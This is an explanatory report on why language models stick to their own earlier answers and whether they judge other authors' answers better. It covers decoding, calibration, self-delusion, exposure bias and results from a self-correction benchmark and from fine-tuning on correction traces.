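# Why language models persist in their own earlier answers, and whether critiquing another answer avoids it

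## How a model writes, and the ways it can be asked to judge an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It writes an answer in small pieces, computing each one from the question and everything it has written so far. Such models often stick to what they have written. When a user asks one to check a wrong answer it gave, it may defend the answer, repeat it or build further statements on it. In this report, "persistence" means this tendency to stick to earlier answers, whether right or wrong.

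A language model conditions each new piece of text on what it has already written. According to a common argument, this commits the model to its first line of reasoning, makes it overconfident, and leads it to add further false statements, so it is better at judging someone else's answer than at reflecting on its own. A model may persist in its earlier answers for at least three reasons: next-token prediction itself, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the influence of any answer already in the context, whoever wrote it. More than one may apply. Telling them apart requires knowing how a model writes and what an experimenter can change.

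### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For example, "learning" can be a single token but more often splits into "learn" and "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

Call the prompt x and the answer y, a sequence of n tokens y₁ to yₙ. The model gives the whole answer the probability

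p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The probability of an answer given the prompt is the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on to the end. The chain rule of probability lets any distribution over sequences be factorised this way, so the equation alone does not make a model persist in its earlier answers. The order matters because the model also generates tokens one at a time, from first to last. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, the software picks one, and that token joins the text on which all later steps depend.

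*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses the question "What is 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer "The answer is 3" to test whether models correct themselves. Suppose that after "The answer is" a model gives "2" a probability of 0.9 and "3" a probability of 0.1. If the software draws at random from these probabilities, it produces "3" in one run in ten on average. In those runs, the model generates every later token from a text that contains "The answer is 3".

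No later step deletes the 3. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) warns that the model cannot roll back an early error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning. The model indeed cannot roll back tokens, but it is less clear that it cannot roll back a conclusion, since it can still write that 3 was a mistake and the answer is 2.

Some models can revise earlier tokens. A diffusion language model, for example, fills in a whole stretch of text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a case where the prompt told such a model to answer first and explain afterwards. By the fourth step, the model's top prediction was 9, which was wrong. Over the next three steps, it finished the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. In other cases, the same model settled on an answer before its reasoning had stabilized,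 so being able to revise does not by itself stop a model from committing too early.

### What training aims at, and what decoding picks

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model so that it gives high probability to a huge body of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3). For a text of n tokens the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

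averaged over the texts. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss. One to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. Minimising this loss is maximum-likelihood training.

Training teaches a language model to match how often each continuation appears in the training text, so the model does not necessarily output the most likely answer. Suppose a phrase in that text continues with "yes" 70 times in 100 and with "no" the other 30. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while a model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39. Because training minimises the loss, it moves the model towards the 70/30 split. More generally, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) state in *Large Language Models* that training brings the model's distribution over texts as close as it can to the distribution of the data, as measured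 by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The text that appears on the screen then depends on a separate choice, the decoding rule. Searching every possible answer for the most likely one is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ answers of only ten tokens. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token at each step, which can miss the most likely sequence. For example, the first token might be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, where A has two equally likely continuations and B has one continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends with a sequence of probability 0.30, while the best sequence starts with B and has probability 0.36.

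Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature first sharpens or flattens those probabilities. At temperature 1, the model above writes "3" in one run out of ten, and at 0.5 in about one out of eighty. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Older work on machine translation shows that a model's most likely output can be far from sensible. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) used an exact search, too slow for practical use, to find the output that a translation model scored highest. Quite often that output was the empty string. Beam search, the usual approximate method, missed the top-scoring output for more than half of the sentences, and often avoided an empty translation as a result. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) drew 1,000 random samples per sentence. In a test with little training data,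 the samples included the beam-search translation for only 4.8% to 8.4% of the inputs. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida and Goyal, 2023) also found degenerate top-scoring outputs outside translation, in variants of LLaMA-7B, an early open language model. For open-ended writing, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reported that decoding for maximum likelihood gives bland text that gets stuck in loops, and proposed sampling from only the small group of tokens that holds most of the probability.

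The wrong answer 3 may be an unlucky draw by a model that would usually write 2, or it may be the model's best guess. In the first case, a second look could recover the 2. In the second, it helps only if it brings new reasoning or new information.

### Post-training and the chat format

A pretrained model, or base model, only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In the standard recipe, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to imitate good answers to sample prompts. Then people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards answers that score well. For example, when a user asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment, the good answer is a polite apology, while the rejected one says that professors have to deal with it. After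 this stage, the assistant's probabilities no longer simply track the frequencies of human text, so "trained to maximise likelihood" describes only part of its training.

Post-training also introduces the chat format. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* explains that early templates had three roles: system for background instructions, user for the human's messages and assistant for the model's replies. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. The model still receives one long sequence, and the role is a label inside it. The label matters because post-training typically trains the model only on the assistant's text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) emphasizes this point.

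Text under the assistant's label need not come from the model. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer by default sends the full conversation with every request, because the service keeps no memory of it. The developer can write the earlier assistant messages by hand, or prefill the next one by ending the request with an unfinished assistant message, such as "The answer is (". The model then continues as if it had written those words. Among Claude models, only 4.5 and earlier accept a prefill. Newer ones return an error, though they still accept handwritten assistant messages earlier in the conversation. Most other closed models do not support prefilling either, so Tsui worked mainly with openly downloadable ones.

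A text's origin is therefore separate from its label. On-policy text is text that the model under test generated, while off-policy text came from elsewhere, even if it appears under the assistant's label. By planting "The answer is 3", an experimenter can show every model the same error under either label, and can choose an error that the model clearly has the knowledge to fix. Such errors are harder to identify among the model's own, since the model may fail to correct one only because it lacks the knowledge. However, a planted error may be one that the model would never make. Planted text may also affect the model differently from its own text. G. and Lindsey found that larger post-trained models predict the next token with more certainty when the preceding text is their own than when another model wrote it.

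### Measuring confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the subject, defines it by sorting N answers into bins according to their confidence and computing

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

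Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Forty fall in the lower bin, with an average confidence of 0.30, and 16 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.40. The other sixty have an average confidence of 0.90, and 42 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.70. The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.16. The model is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one, but the formula adds the absolute values of the two gaps. A high calibration error therefore does not prove overconfidence. Testing for overconfidence requires comparing average confidence with average accuracy, which are 0.66 and 0.58 in this example.

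A low error can mislead too. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that random guesses in proportion to how often each label occurs can score perfectly. Similarly, a model that got 58 of 100 answers right and gave each one 58% confidence would have an error of zero, though it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Many studies also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which would be 0.24 for that model and 0 for a perfect one.

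Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measure a model's confidence in four ways in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. On a multiple-choice question, they read the probability of the token for each option. In P(True), they ask the model whether a given answer is correct and read the probability of the token "true". They also ask the model to write a percentage, or to choose among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they convert to numbers between 0 and 1. These methods can give different results, so a confidence figure is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

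### Four ways to put an answer before a model

Suppose a model has wrongly written "The answer is 3". An experimenter has four main ways to test whether the model can find the mistake.

(a) The model reflects on its answer in the same conversation. The 3 appears under the assistant's label, with any reasoning that led to it, and the model gets no outside information. Some systems described as self-correcting don't fit this description because they give the model new evidence. Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* reports that some check facts with a search engine.

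(b) The experimenter presents the same words to the model as someone else's, either by moving them into a user's message or by using a fresh context. A fresh context is a new session that contains the question and the answer but not the conversation that produced the answer.

(c) The model judges another author's answer without having answered the question first. That answer might be 4, or it might be 3 reached through different steps.

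(d) The model gives its own answer and then sees another. Its answer of 3 is still in the conversation when the user tells it that someone else got 2.

| Arrangement | Role label on the judged answer | History in the context | Author | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Reflection in the same context | Assistant | Question, answer and any visible reasoning | The model | "3" |
| (b) Same text as a user's | User | Question; the answer no longer has an assistant turn of its own | The model | "3", word for word |
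| (b) Same text in a fresh context | Usually user | Question only | The model | "3", word for word |
| (c) Another author's answer, none of its own | Usually user | Question only | Someone else | Usually different |
| (d) Another answer after its own | Usually user | Question and the model's own "3" | Someone else | Usually different, here "2" |

The phrase "critiquing an external answer" can refer to (b), (c) or (d), and the results for one do not carry over to the others. Comparing (a) with the first form of (b) is the cleanest test of the role label, because the answer's author and wording stay the same. Even then, something else usually changes along with the label. Tsui points out that moving an answer from the assistant's message to the user's also moves it to a different turn, and that the design cannot separate the two effects. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ask for a percentage,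 they write "your answer" under one label and "the answer" under the other.

A fresh context also removes the reasoning behind the 3, so an improvement could come from the new label or from the missing history. Going from (b) to (c) changes the author and nearly always the content too, so if a model finds more mistakes in other people's answers, those mistakes may just be easier to find. In (d), the second answer also gives the model new information, so a model that reads "2" next to its own "3" can switch to the right answer without criticising either.

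## The view that predicting the next token itself commits a model

The simplest explanation of persistence relies only on the training objective. Most text is consistent. An author who writes that a bridge opened in 1932 rarely writes in the next sentence that it opened in 1940, and a proof that sets x to 4 goes on using 4. A model that predicts such text well must assign more probability to a continuation that agrees with the opening than to one that retracts it. After "The answer is 3", it should predict an explanation of why the answer is 3.

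This prediction is right for text written by people, who usually have some reason for what they write and tend to delete the mistakes they spot before anyone else reads them. It goes wrong when the model itself produced the 3, perhaps through an unlucky draw. No author had a reason for that 3, but the model continues as though one did.

### The model's own output as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) make this idea precise in *Shaking the foundations*. They imagine two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of many such games, which show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. In these records, every opened box contains the prize.

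The model predicts the expert's games as well as anyone could. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert opens a box, it correctly predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. When the model plays by sampling a box from its own predictions, it picks at random but is still certain that the box holds the prize, and it is wrong in half of the games. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model treats its own action as evidence of where the prize is, which only the expert knew.

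Call the hidden fact θ and the action a. When the expert acts, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the fact after the action:

p(θ | a) = p(a | θ) p(θ) / Σ p(a | θ′) p(θ′)

where the sum runs over all possible values θ′ of the hidden fact. The factor p(a | θ) is there because the expert's choice depends on the fact. The model's random choice does not, so that factor should drop out:

p(θ | do(a)) = p(θ)

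The notation do(a) comes from the theory of causation and means that something outside the usual process set the action. A language model that treats its own output as ordinary text computes the first formula when it should compute the second.

Real authors are less reliable than the expert with the boxes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which the model rates as equally likely, and suppose that authors state the true one 90% of the time. The model samples a first statement and happens to write "A". If it treats this statement as an author's, the probability that A is true becomes

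0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The draw carried no information, so the probability of A should have stayed at 0.5. If each statement depends only on the truth, the next one will be "A" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, when it should be 0.5. After a second "A", the implied probability that A is true is 0.988. A model that reported 90% confidence after its first statement would be right only half the time, even though nothing is wrong with its predictions of human text.

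The same arithmetic weakens a user's corrections. Suppose a user who is right 90% of the time replies "B". The model's "A" and the user's "B" cancel, so each answer has a probability of 0.5. If the model had ignored its own statement, A would have a probability of 0.1. Ortega and colleagues open their report with an invented conversation of this kind, in which a fast-food assistant says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it has tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question.

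They also simulated the effect over many steps, using a five-armed gambling machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert being imitated pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. When the imitator counted its own earlier pulls as evidence, two of three runs settled on a wrong arm, and one of these pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When it learned only from the payouts, all three runs came to favour the best arm. Three runs per method illustrate the derivation but do not measure how strong the effect is in a language model.

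### When the effect should be weak or strong

The derivation depends on a hidden common cause, which shaped both the earlier and later words of human authors and which the model cannot determine from the prompt. If there is none, the two formulas agree and the delusion disappears. Ortega and colleagues add that the delusion should be negligible when the prompt contains enough information about the hidden cause.

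Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.99 from the question alone but writes "A" by chance. The probability of A then rises from 0.01 to only 0.08, and the next statement favours B with probability 0.83, so the model will probably contradict itself. If the hidden fact is the answer to the question, the derivation therefore predicts strong persistence when the model starts with no clear favourite among the answers, and little when it writes a wrong answer despite giving the correct one a high probability, as with "What is 1 + 1?".

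The hidden cause can also be something about the author, such as an intention or a mood. "The answer is 3" might come from a joke or from a pupil who cannot add, and both make further wrong sums more likely. A model could therefore compute that the sum is 2 and still predict more errors. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that two models often got the last digit of a number wrong when they wrote out the whole number, but did better when given the correct earlier digits. One possible reason it gives is that a model may predict more wrong digits after producing some.

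A model is sometimes right to treat its own words as evidence. If it calculates that 17 × 24 is 408 and writes down the result, the 408 is useful in the next step because a computation produced it. The delusion concerns text that carries less information than the same words would if a human had written them.

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, may make the delusion worse. In pretraining, every text comes from outside the model and can give it new information. If a cardiology textbook mentions an unfamiliar drug, the model predicts the rest of the page better by assuming that the drug exists and treats the heart. Instruction tuning then steers the model towards text that a competent author would write. If the tuned model invents a fact it lacks, the invention appears in what looks like an expert's answer, so the model continues as if a reliable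 source had supplied it. The words "I was wrong" also fit poorly in such an answer, because an ideal expert would not have made the mistake.

This effect could be large in the two-answer example. If the model treats its text as written by authors who are right 99% of the time, a single random "A" raises the probability that A is correct to 0.99, and the next statement agrees with probability 0.98. If the authors are right 60% of the time, the figures are 0.6 and 0.52. It is a conjecture that instruction tuning raises the reliability a model implicitly assigns to its own text.

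Other parts of post-training may have the opposite effect. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a model that cannot identify the author of a research paper, guesses "Maxwell", and then builds on the guess because the name is now in its context. They argue that training the model on the results of its own actions would help, but that a larger model or more data of the same kind would not, because the problem lies in what the data leave out.

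They tested this in a simulated game in which a player must set 15 switches to a secret code. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five changed. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so their games always ended with an open lock. A small network trained on these games learned to expect success after its own guesses as well. The researchers then trained it on games it had played itself, with the failures marked as failures. Their measure of delusion, the divergence between the predicted and the true chances that the lock would open, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The network became much less sure of its guesses, but its accuracy in finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

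Reinforcement learning also trains assistants on their own outputs, so it could reduce the delusion in language models too, though Douglas and colleagues did not test any full-size ones. The derivation also assumes that a model treats its own text like anyone else's. G. and Lindsey found that larger post-trained models predict with more certainty after their own text than after another model's, which suggests that the assumption is not strictly true.

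### A model of commitment and its test

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, apply a similar idea to written reasoning. Their commitment model has three stages:

1. The language model draws a first hypothesis from the question.
2. It writes its reasoning token by token, conditioning each token on the question, the hypothesis and the reasoning so far.
3. It produces an answer and a confidence from the whole text.

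In a real model, the first few tokens of the reasoning play the part of the hypothesis.

They derive from this that longer reasoning raises confidence but leaves accuracy unchanged. The proof assumes that the chance of writing a token that supports the hypothesis never falls as the reasoning gets longer, and that confidence rises with the share of supporting tokens. It also assumes that the final answer is right exactly when the first hypothesis was. This rules out a change of answer, so the proof shows how commitment would affect confidence but gives no reason to expect models to commit. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise a hypothesis midway.

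Their experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and 47 trick questions. One asks how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-metre wall if it climbs 3 metres each day and slides back 2 each night. The answer is 8, though 10 is tempting. Four prompts asked for different amounts of reasoning, from none to a full exploration with checks, and the model then stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. In the table below, mean confidence is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap.

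| Reasoning | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Full exploration | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

With the most reasoning, confidence was 3 percentage points higher than with no reasoning and accuracy was 28 points higher, so overconfidence halved. The commitment model predicts that overconfidence should grow. The best evidence for it is that accuracy fell by 8 points and confidence rose by about 1 when the reasoning went from two or three sentences to a step-by-step solution, but with so few questions, that could easily be chance.

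Hiremath and Hiremath emphasize the last column, which shows the worst calibration after brief reasoning. But that column's figures cannot come from the same answers as the others. The calibration error adds up the sizes of the gaps in all bins, so it can never be smaller than the overall gap, yet the first row pairs an error of 0.044 with a gap of 0.493. Also, only 574 of 1,368 replies, including some from a larger model, contained a usable answer and confidence. If the model tended to hedge when unsure, the usable replies overstate its confidence.

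The paper cites a wrong answer to a logic question as a sign of lock-in. The model gave this answer with full confidence both without reasoning and after brief reasoning. But these were separate runs, and the first contained no reasoning that could have locked the answer in. The model may have favoured the wrong answer from the start.

### Exposure bias

An older concern about next-token training is that it leaves a model unprepared for its own mistakes. In training, the model predicts each word from the real words before it, a procedure called teacher forcing. When it generates text, it predicts each word from its own earlier words, which may contain errors unlike any it saw in training. Researchers call this problem exposure bias, and many expected it to make text steadily worse as it gets longer.

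Exposure bias and self-delusion should produce different symptoms, though they are easy to confuse. A model with exposure bias predicts badly when continuing its own text, so its output should become incoherent. Self-delusion affects even a perfect predictor of human text, whose output should stay coherent but be wrong.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, measured how much the mismatch harms generated text. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either a real passage or one it had written. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real passages should be much better, and increasingly so for longer passages. On five automatic measures, the ratio between the two scores, where 1 means no difference, stayed between 0.998 and 1.008 for passages of 20 to 60 words. Human raters saw a gap of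 about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the passage, and neither gap clearly grew with passage length.

The researchers also shuffled the words of a real passage before the model continued it. The continuation scored 6% to 10% worse at first, but the gap shrank as the model wrote more, an effect that He and colleagues call self-recovery.

These results count against the idea that text must get worse as it gets longer. They are weaker evidence about persistence, because the raters judged whether a continuation was well written and fitted the passage, not whether it was true. A self-deluded model would also write text like one of the samples, in which the model continued its own biography of Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam by making him chief flying instructor at "Moth City".

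Exposure bias does show up elsewhere. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports that a speech model's performance drops considerably on every measure when it works from its own earlier audio tokens. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports that, in a small image-and-text model trained to imitate a larger one, total error grew faster with length on the model's own text than on given text. A constant extra error per token would also produce that pattern, so the result does not show that each error makes the next one worse.

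*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical reason for the mixed results, which depends on whether the type of model being trained can represent the distribution of the data. If it can, next-token training brings the model close to that distribution given enough data, and the guarantee does not get worse as the text gets longer. If it can't, the error can grow with length. In some cases, the best available model is within a squared distance of ε² from the data, while the one that training finds is off by an amount proportional to ε² times the length, up to a ceiling. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective that adds up a loss for each token can avoid this problem entirely. A small model that imitates a much larger one could plausibly have it.

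### The compounding-error argument

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, presented a well-known argument that language models of this type are "doomed". If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of error, the probability of an answer with no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.13 for 200. LeCun also states on his slide that the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated the claim in September 2025.

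The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Because the third assumption is already an extreme form of persistence, the argument cannot explain why models persist.

Miranda instead suggests a process with two states, on track and off track, in which the model can return to the track after leaving it. Suppose the model leaves the track with probability 0.01 per token and returns with probability 0.1. After 100 tokens, it has about a 0.91 probability of being on track. The text may contain a mistake, but if only the final answer counts, a mistake the model has corrected does no harm.

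Models do sometimes correct their errors. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) quotes a model that was asked which river flows through the German city of Braunschweig. It named the Oder and, in the same sentence, denied that the Oder flows through the city. It could do so only because each new token depends on the earlier ones, which is also why models build on their errors. *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Single cases refute the claim that models never correct their errors, but they don't show how often models do so.

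Another reply is that the error rate is not constant. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most of the risk of error falls on a few key tokens, such as factual claims and turns in an argument, while grammar and context nearly determine the rest. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If nine tokens in a hundred-token text each have a 1% chance of error and the others almost none, the whole text is correct with probability about 0.91. Arbuzov and colleagues based this account on other people's results and have not fitted it to data. The account still includes persistence, because a mistake on a key token moves the model to a different line of thought, and the later tokens then agree with the mistake.

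Persistence conflicts with the assumption that statements are independent. In the two-answer example, each statement is true half the time. If the statements were independent, both would be true in 25% of texts. Because the second tends to agree with the first, both are true in 41% of texts and both are false in another 41%. Persistence therefore concentrates errors in fewer answers, making both fully correct and fully wrong answers more common.

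### Whether likelihood training implies persistence

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that a next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts. This includes a distribution in which a correction follows every error. Training matches the frequencies in the data, so if writers correct "1 + 1 is 3" 70% of the time, a model learns to do so 70% of the time. Likelihood training therefore leads to persistence only if corrections are rare in the data. They probably are rare in published text, and may be even rarer in the example answers used in post-training.

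The self-delusion result has the same limit, because it depends on how reliable and consistent the authors in the data are. Given a hidden common cause and authors who are usually right and consistent, it follows mathematically that a good predictor will treat its own output as stronger evidence than it is. If authors typically stated a wrong answer first and the right one second, a good predictor would contradict its opening statement most of the time.

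A model's behaviour also depends on more than its training objective. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so a correction that would start with a 30% token never appears if another token has 70%. This can make the model seem more committed to its answer than its probabilities imply. In addition, the loss scores predictions only on text in the training data. After an error unlike any in that text, the objective does not determine what should come next, so the model's behaviour depends on how it generalizes.

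The clearest evidence that next-token training can itself cause a bad commitment is a puzzle that Bachmann and Nagarajan designed. Several paths lead from a central point, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because it requires looking ahead to the goal. After that, the model can find each point by looking up a single connection from the previous one. Teacher forcing always supplies the correct previous point, so the model can learn the lookup without learning to plan, and little in the training signal teaches it the first step. Both network designs they tested failed, although the puzzle is easy to solve by tracing the path back from the goal. A model that has learned only the lookup guesses a first step and follows that path to its end, even if it doesn't lead to the goal.

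Models trained to predict several future tokens at once solved the puzzle in some settings, so the failure was due to the training method and not to writing one token at a time. But the training method explains only the bad first step. The model never turns back because no path in its training data does. If the data had included wrong turns followed by a return to the centre, the same loss would have rewarded the model for predicting the return.

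## The view that post-training and the assistant's role create the persistence

Another explanation is that post-training causes the persistence. In the example conversations used for post-training, the assistant's answers are nearly always right the first time, while users make mistakes that the assistant often points out. A model trained on these conversations gets a lot of practice at correcting users but almost none at correcting the assistant's own answers. As a result, it may be able to correct an error but fail to do so when the error is in its own turn, because text there does not prompt a correction.

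Self-delusion should be weak on questions as easy as "What is 1 + 1?". If the assistant's role causes the persistence, a model could fail to correct even "The answer is 3" in its own turn, yet correct the same words when they are labeled as the user's.

### The same error under two labels

Tsui's Self-Correction Bench, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, tests this directly. Each item pairs a question with a wrong answer. In the internal condition, the question is in the user's message and the wrong answer is in the assistant's turn, which the model continues. In the external condition, the user's message contains both, and the model replies. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the reply reaches the right answer. Gemini and two judges from other companies all agreed on 95% of a sample of 238 replies.

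The benchmark has three datasets:

- SCLI5 contains 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The planted answer is off by one or picks the wrong one of two numbers.
- GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 grade-school word problems. A language model inserted one mistake into a correct solution, such as a misreading, a bad plan or a slip in the arithmetic, and carried it through to a wrong answer.
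- PRM800K-SC contains 448 harder problems with more realistic errors. One asks how many ways 5 Democrats, 5 Republicans and 1 Independent can sit around a table if each party sits together. The planted solution halves the 120 possible orders within each large party and arrives at 7,200 instead of 28,800.

Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − internal accuracy / external accuracy

A version of Llama-3.1-8B with some extra training solved 55.6% of the GSM8K-SC problems when the error was in the user's turn and 36.3% when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 36.3/55.6 = 0.347. A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and a negative value means it does better with errors in its own turn. Dividing by the accuracy on errors in the user's turn is meant to remove errors that the model lacks the knowledge to fix.

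The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly downloadable models that do not reason at length before answering. The table shows their mean accuracies, including those from three runs in which Tsui added one word after the error in the assistant's turn.

| Where the error stands | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 0.910 | 0.881 | 0.620 |
| Assistant's turn | 0.499 | 0.183 | 0.200 |
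| Assistant's turn, then "Wait" | 0.957 | 0.796 | 0.504 |
| Assistant's turn, then "But" | 0.922 | 0.611 | 0.430 |
| Assistant's turn, then "However" | 0.897 | 0.602 | 0.438 |

Results varied widely around the average. When the error was in the model's own turn, Llama-4-Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial answers, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%. Qwen3-14B can clearly add 1 and 1, so self-delusion about the sum cannot explain its result. Yet it did better on the hardest dataset, where it corrected 25.4%. One possible reason is that "The answer is 3." looks like a finished message, so the model is most likely to stop there. If so, part of the blind spot on SCLI5 comes from the model ending its message rather than defending its answer.

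The effect also appears in Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model that accepted prefilled text, which had blind spots of 57%, 33% and 34% on the three datasets. On a task about tracking objects as people swap them, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 99.6% of cases when the error was in the user's message, but only 9.6% when it was in the model's own turn. When Tsui raised the limit on PRM800K-SC from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 0.775 to 0.938 on external errors but only from 0.475 to 0.509 on internal ones.

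These results show that models often leave errors uncorrected in their own turn, though they can fix the same errors in a user's message. The label may not be the only cause, because the model also starts a new reply when the error is in the user's message.

### Correction words in the training data

To find out why models react this way, Tsui counted correction markers, words such as "wait", in post-training data. Datasets of example answers contain few cases of a writer making an error and then correcting it. Correction markers are much more common in text from models trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Tsui's explanation is that people write and prefer polished answers, and that synthetic datasets inherit this preference because the models that produce them learned from people.

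Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. OLMo-3 is especially useful because its developers released checkpoints from every stage. On mathematics problems, it wrote "wait" about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training. Mid-training continues pretraining on selected data, which for OLMo-3 included written-out reasoning. Similarly, 13 of 14 models whose base versions lacked the word picked it up from fine-tuning on reasoning traces, which are records of a model working through problems step by step.

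Reinforcement learning rarely introduced the word. In 18 runs that started from base models without it, accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word still appeared fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens in 17 of them.

This supports Tsui's claim that correction words come from the training data. However, models are trained on some of that data before post-training, so a base model may already have the habit. The comparison is also observational, and the models differ in other ways besides whether their data contained "wait".

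Counting words like "Wait" is also a rough way to measure self-correction. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait", and it then used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the word did not appear in a sample of three million tokens, yet the model's accuracy on the problems rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

### Training on examples of correction

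If a lack of examples of error correction causes the blind spot, adding them should shrink it. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two epochs on 5,306 reasoning traces that contained errors and corrections. The traces came from a 10% sample of a public dataset and were limited to 1,024 tokens each. This limit removed most of the mathematics, so over 98% of the traces were about other subjects.

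| Dataset | Internal accuracy, before → after | External accuracy, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 0.136 → 0.619 | 0.797 → 0.678 | 0.829 → 0.088 |
| GSM8K-SC | 0.019 → 0.363 | 0.652 → 0.556 | 0.971 → 0.347 |
| PRM800K-SC | 0.020 → 0.232 | 0.181 → 0.295 | 0.889 → 0.212 |

The average blind spot fell by 76.0%. The traces contained very little mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting rather than how to solve these problems. Based on a comparison run on altered data, Tsui credited the error-correction content with a large share of the improvement. Even the altered solutions ruled out wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which resembles trial and correction.

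The blind spot shrank on the first two datasets partly because performance on users' errors got worse. If external accuracy on GSM8K-SC had stayed at 0.652, the blind spot would have been 0.443 instead of 0.347. The large rise in internal accuracy, from 0.019 to 0.363, is better evidence.

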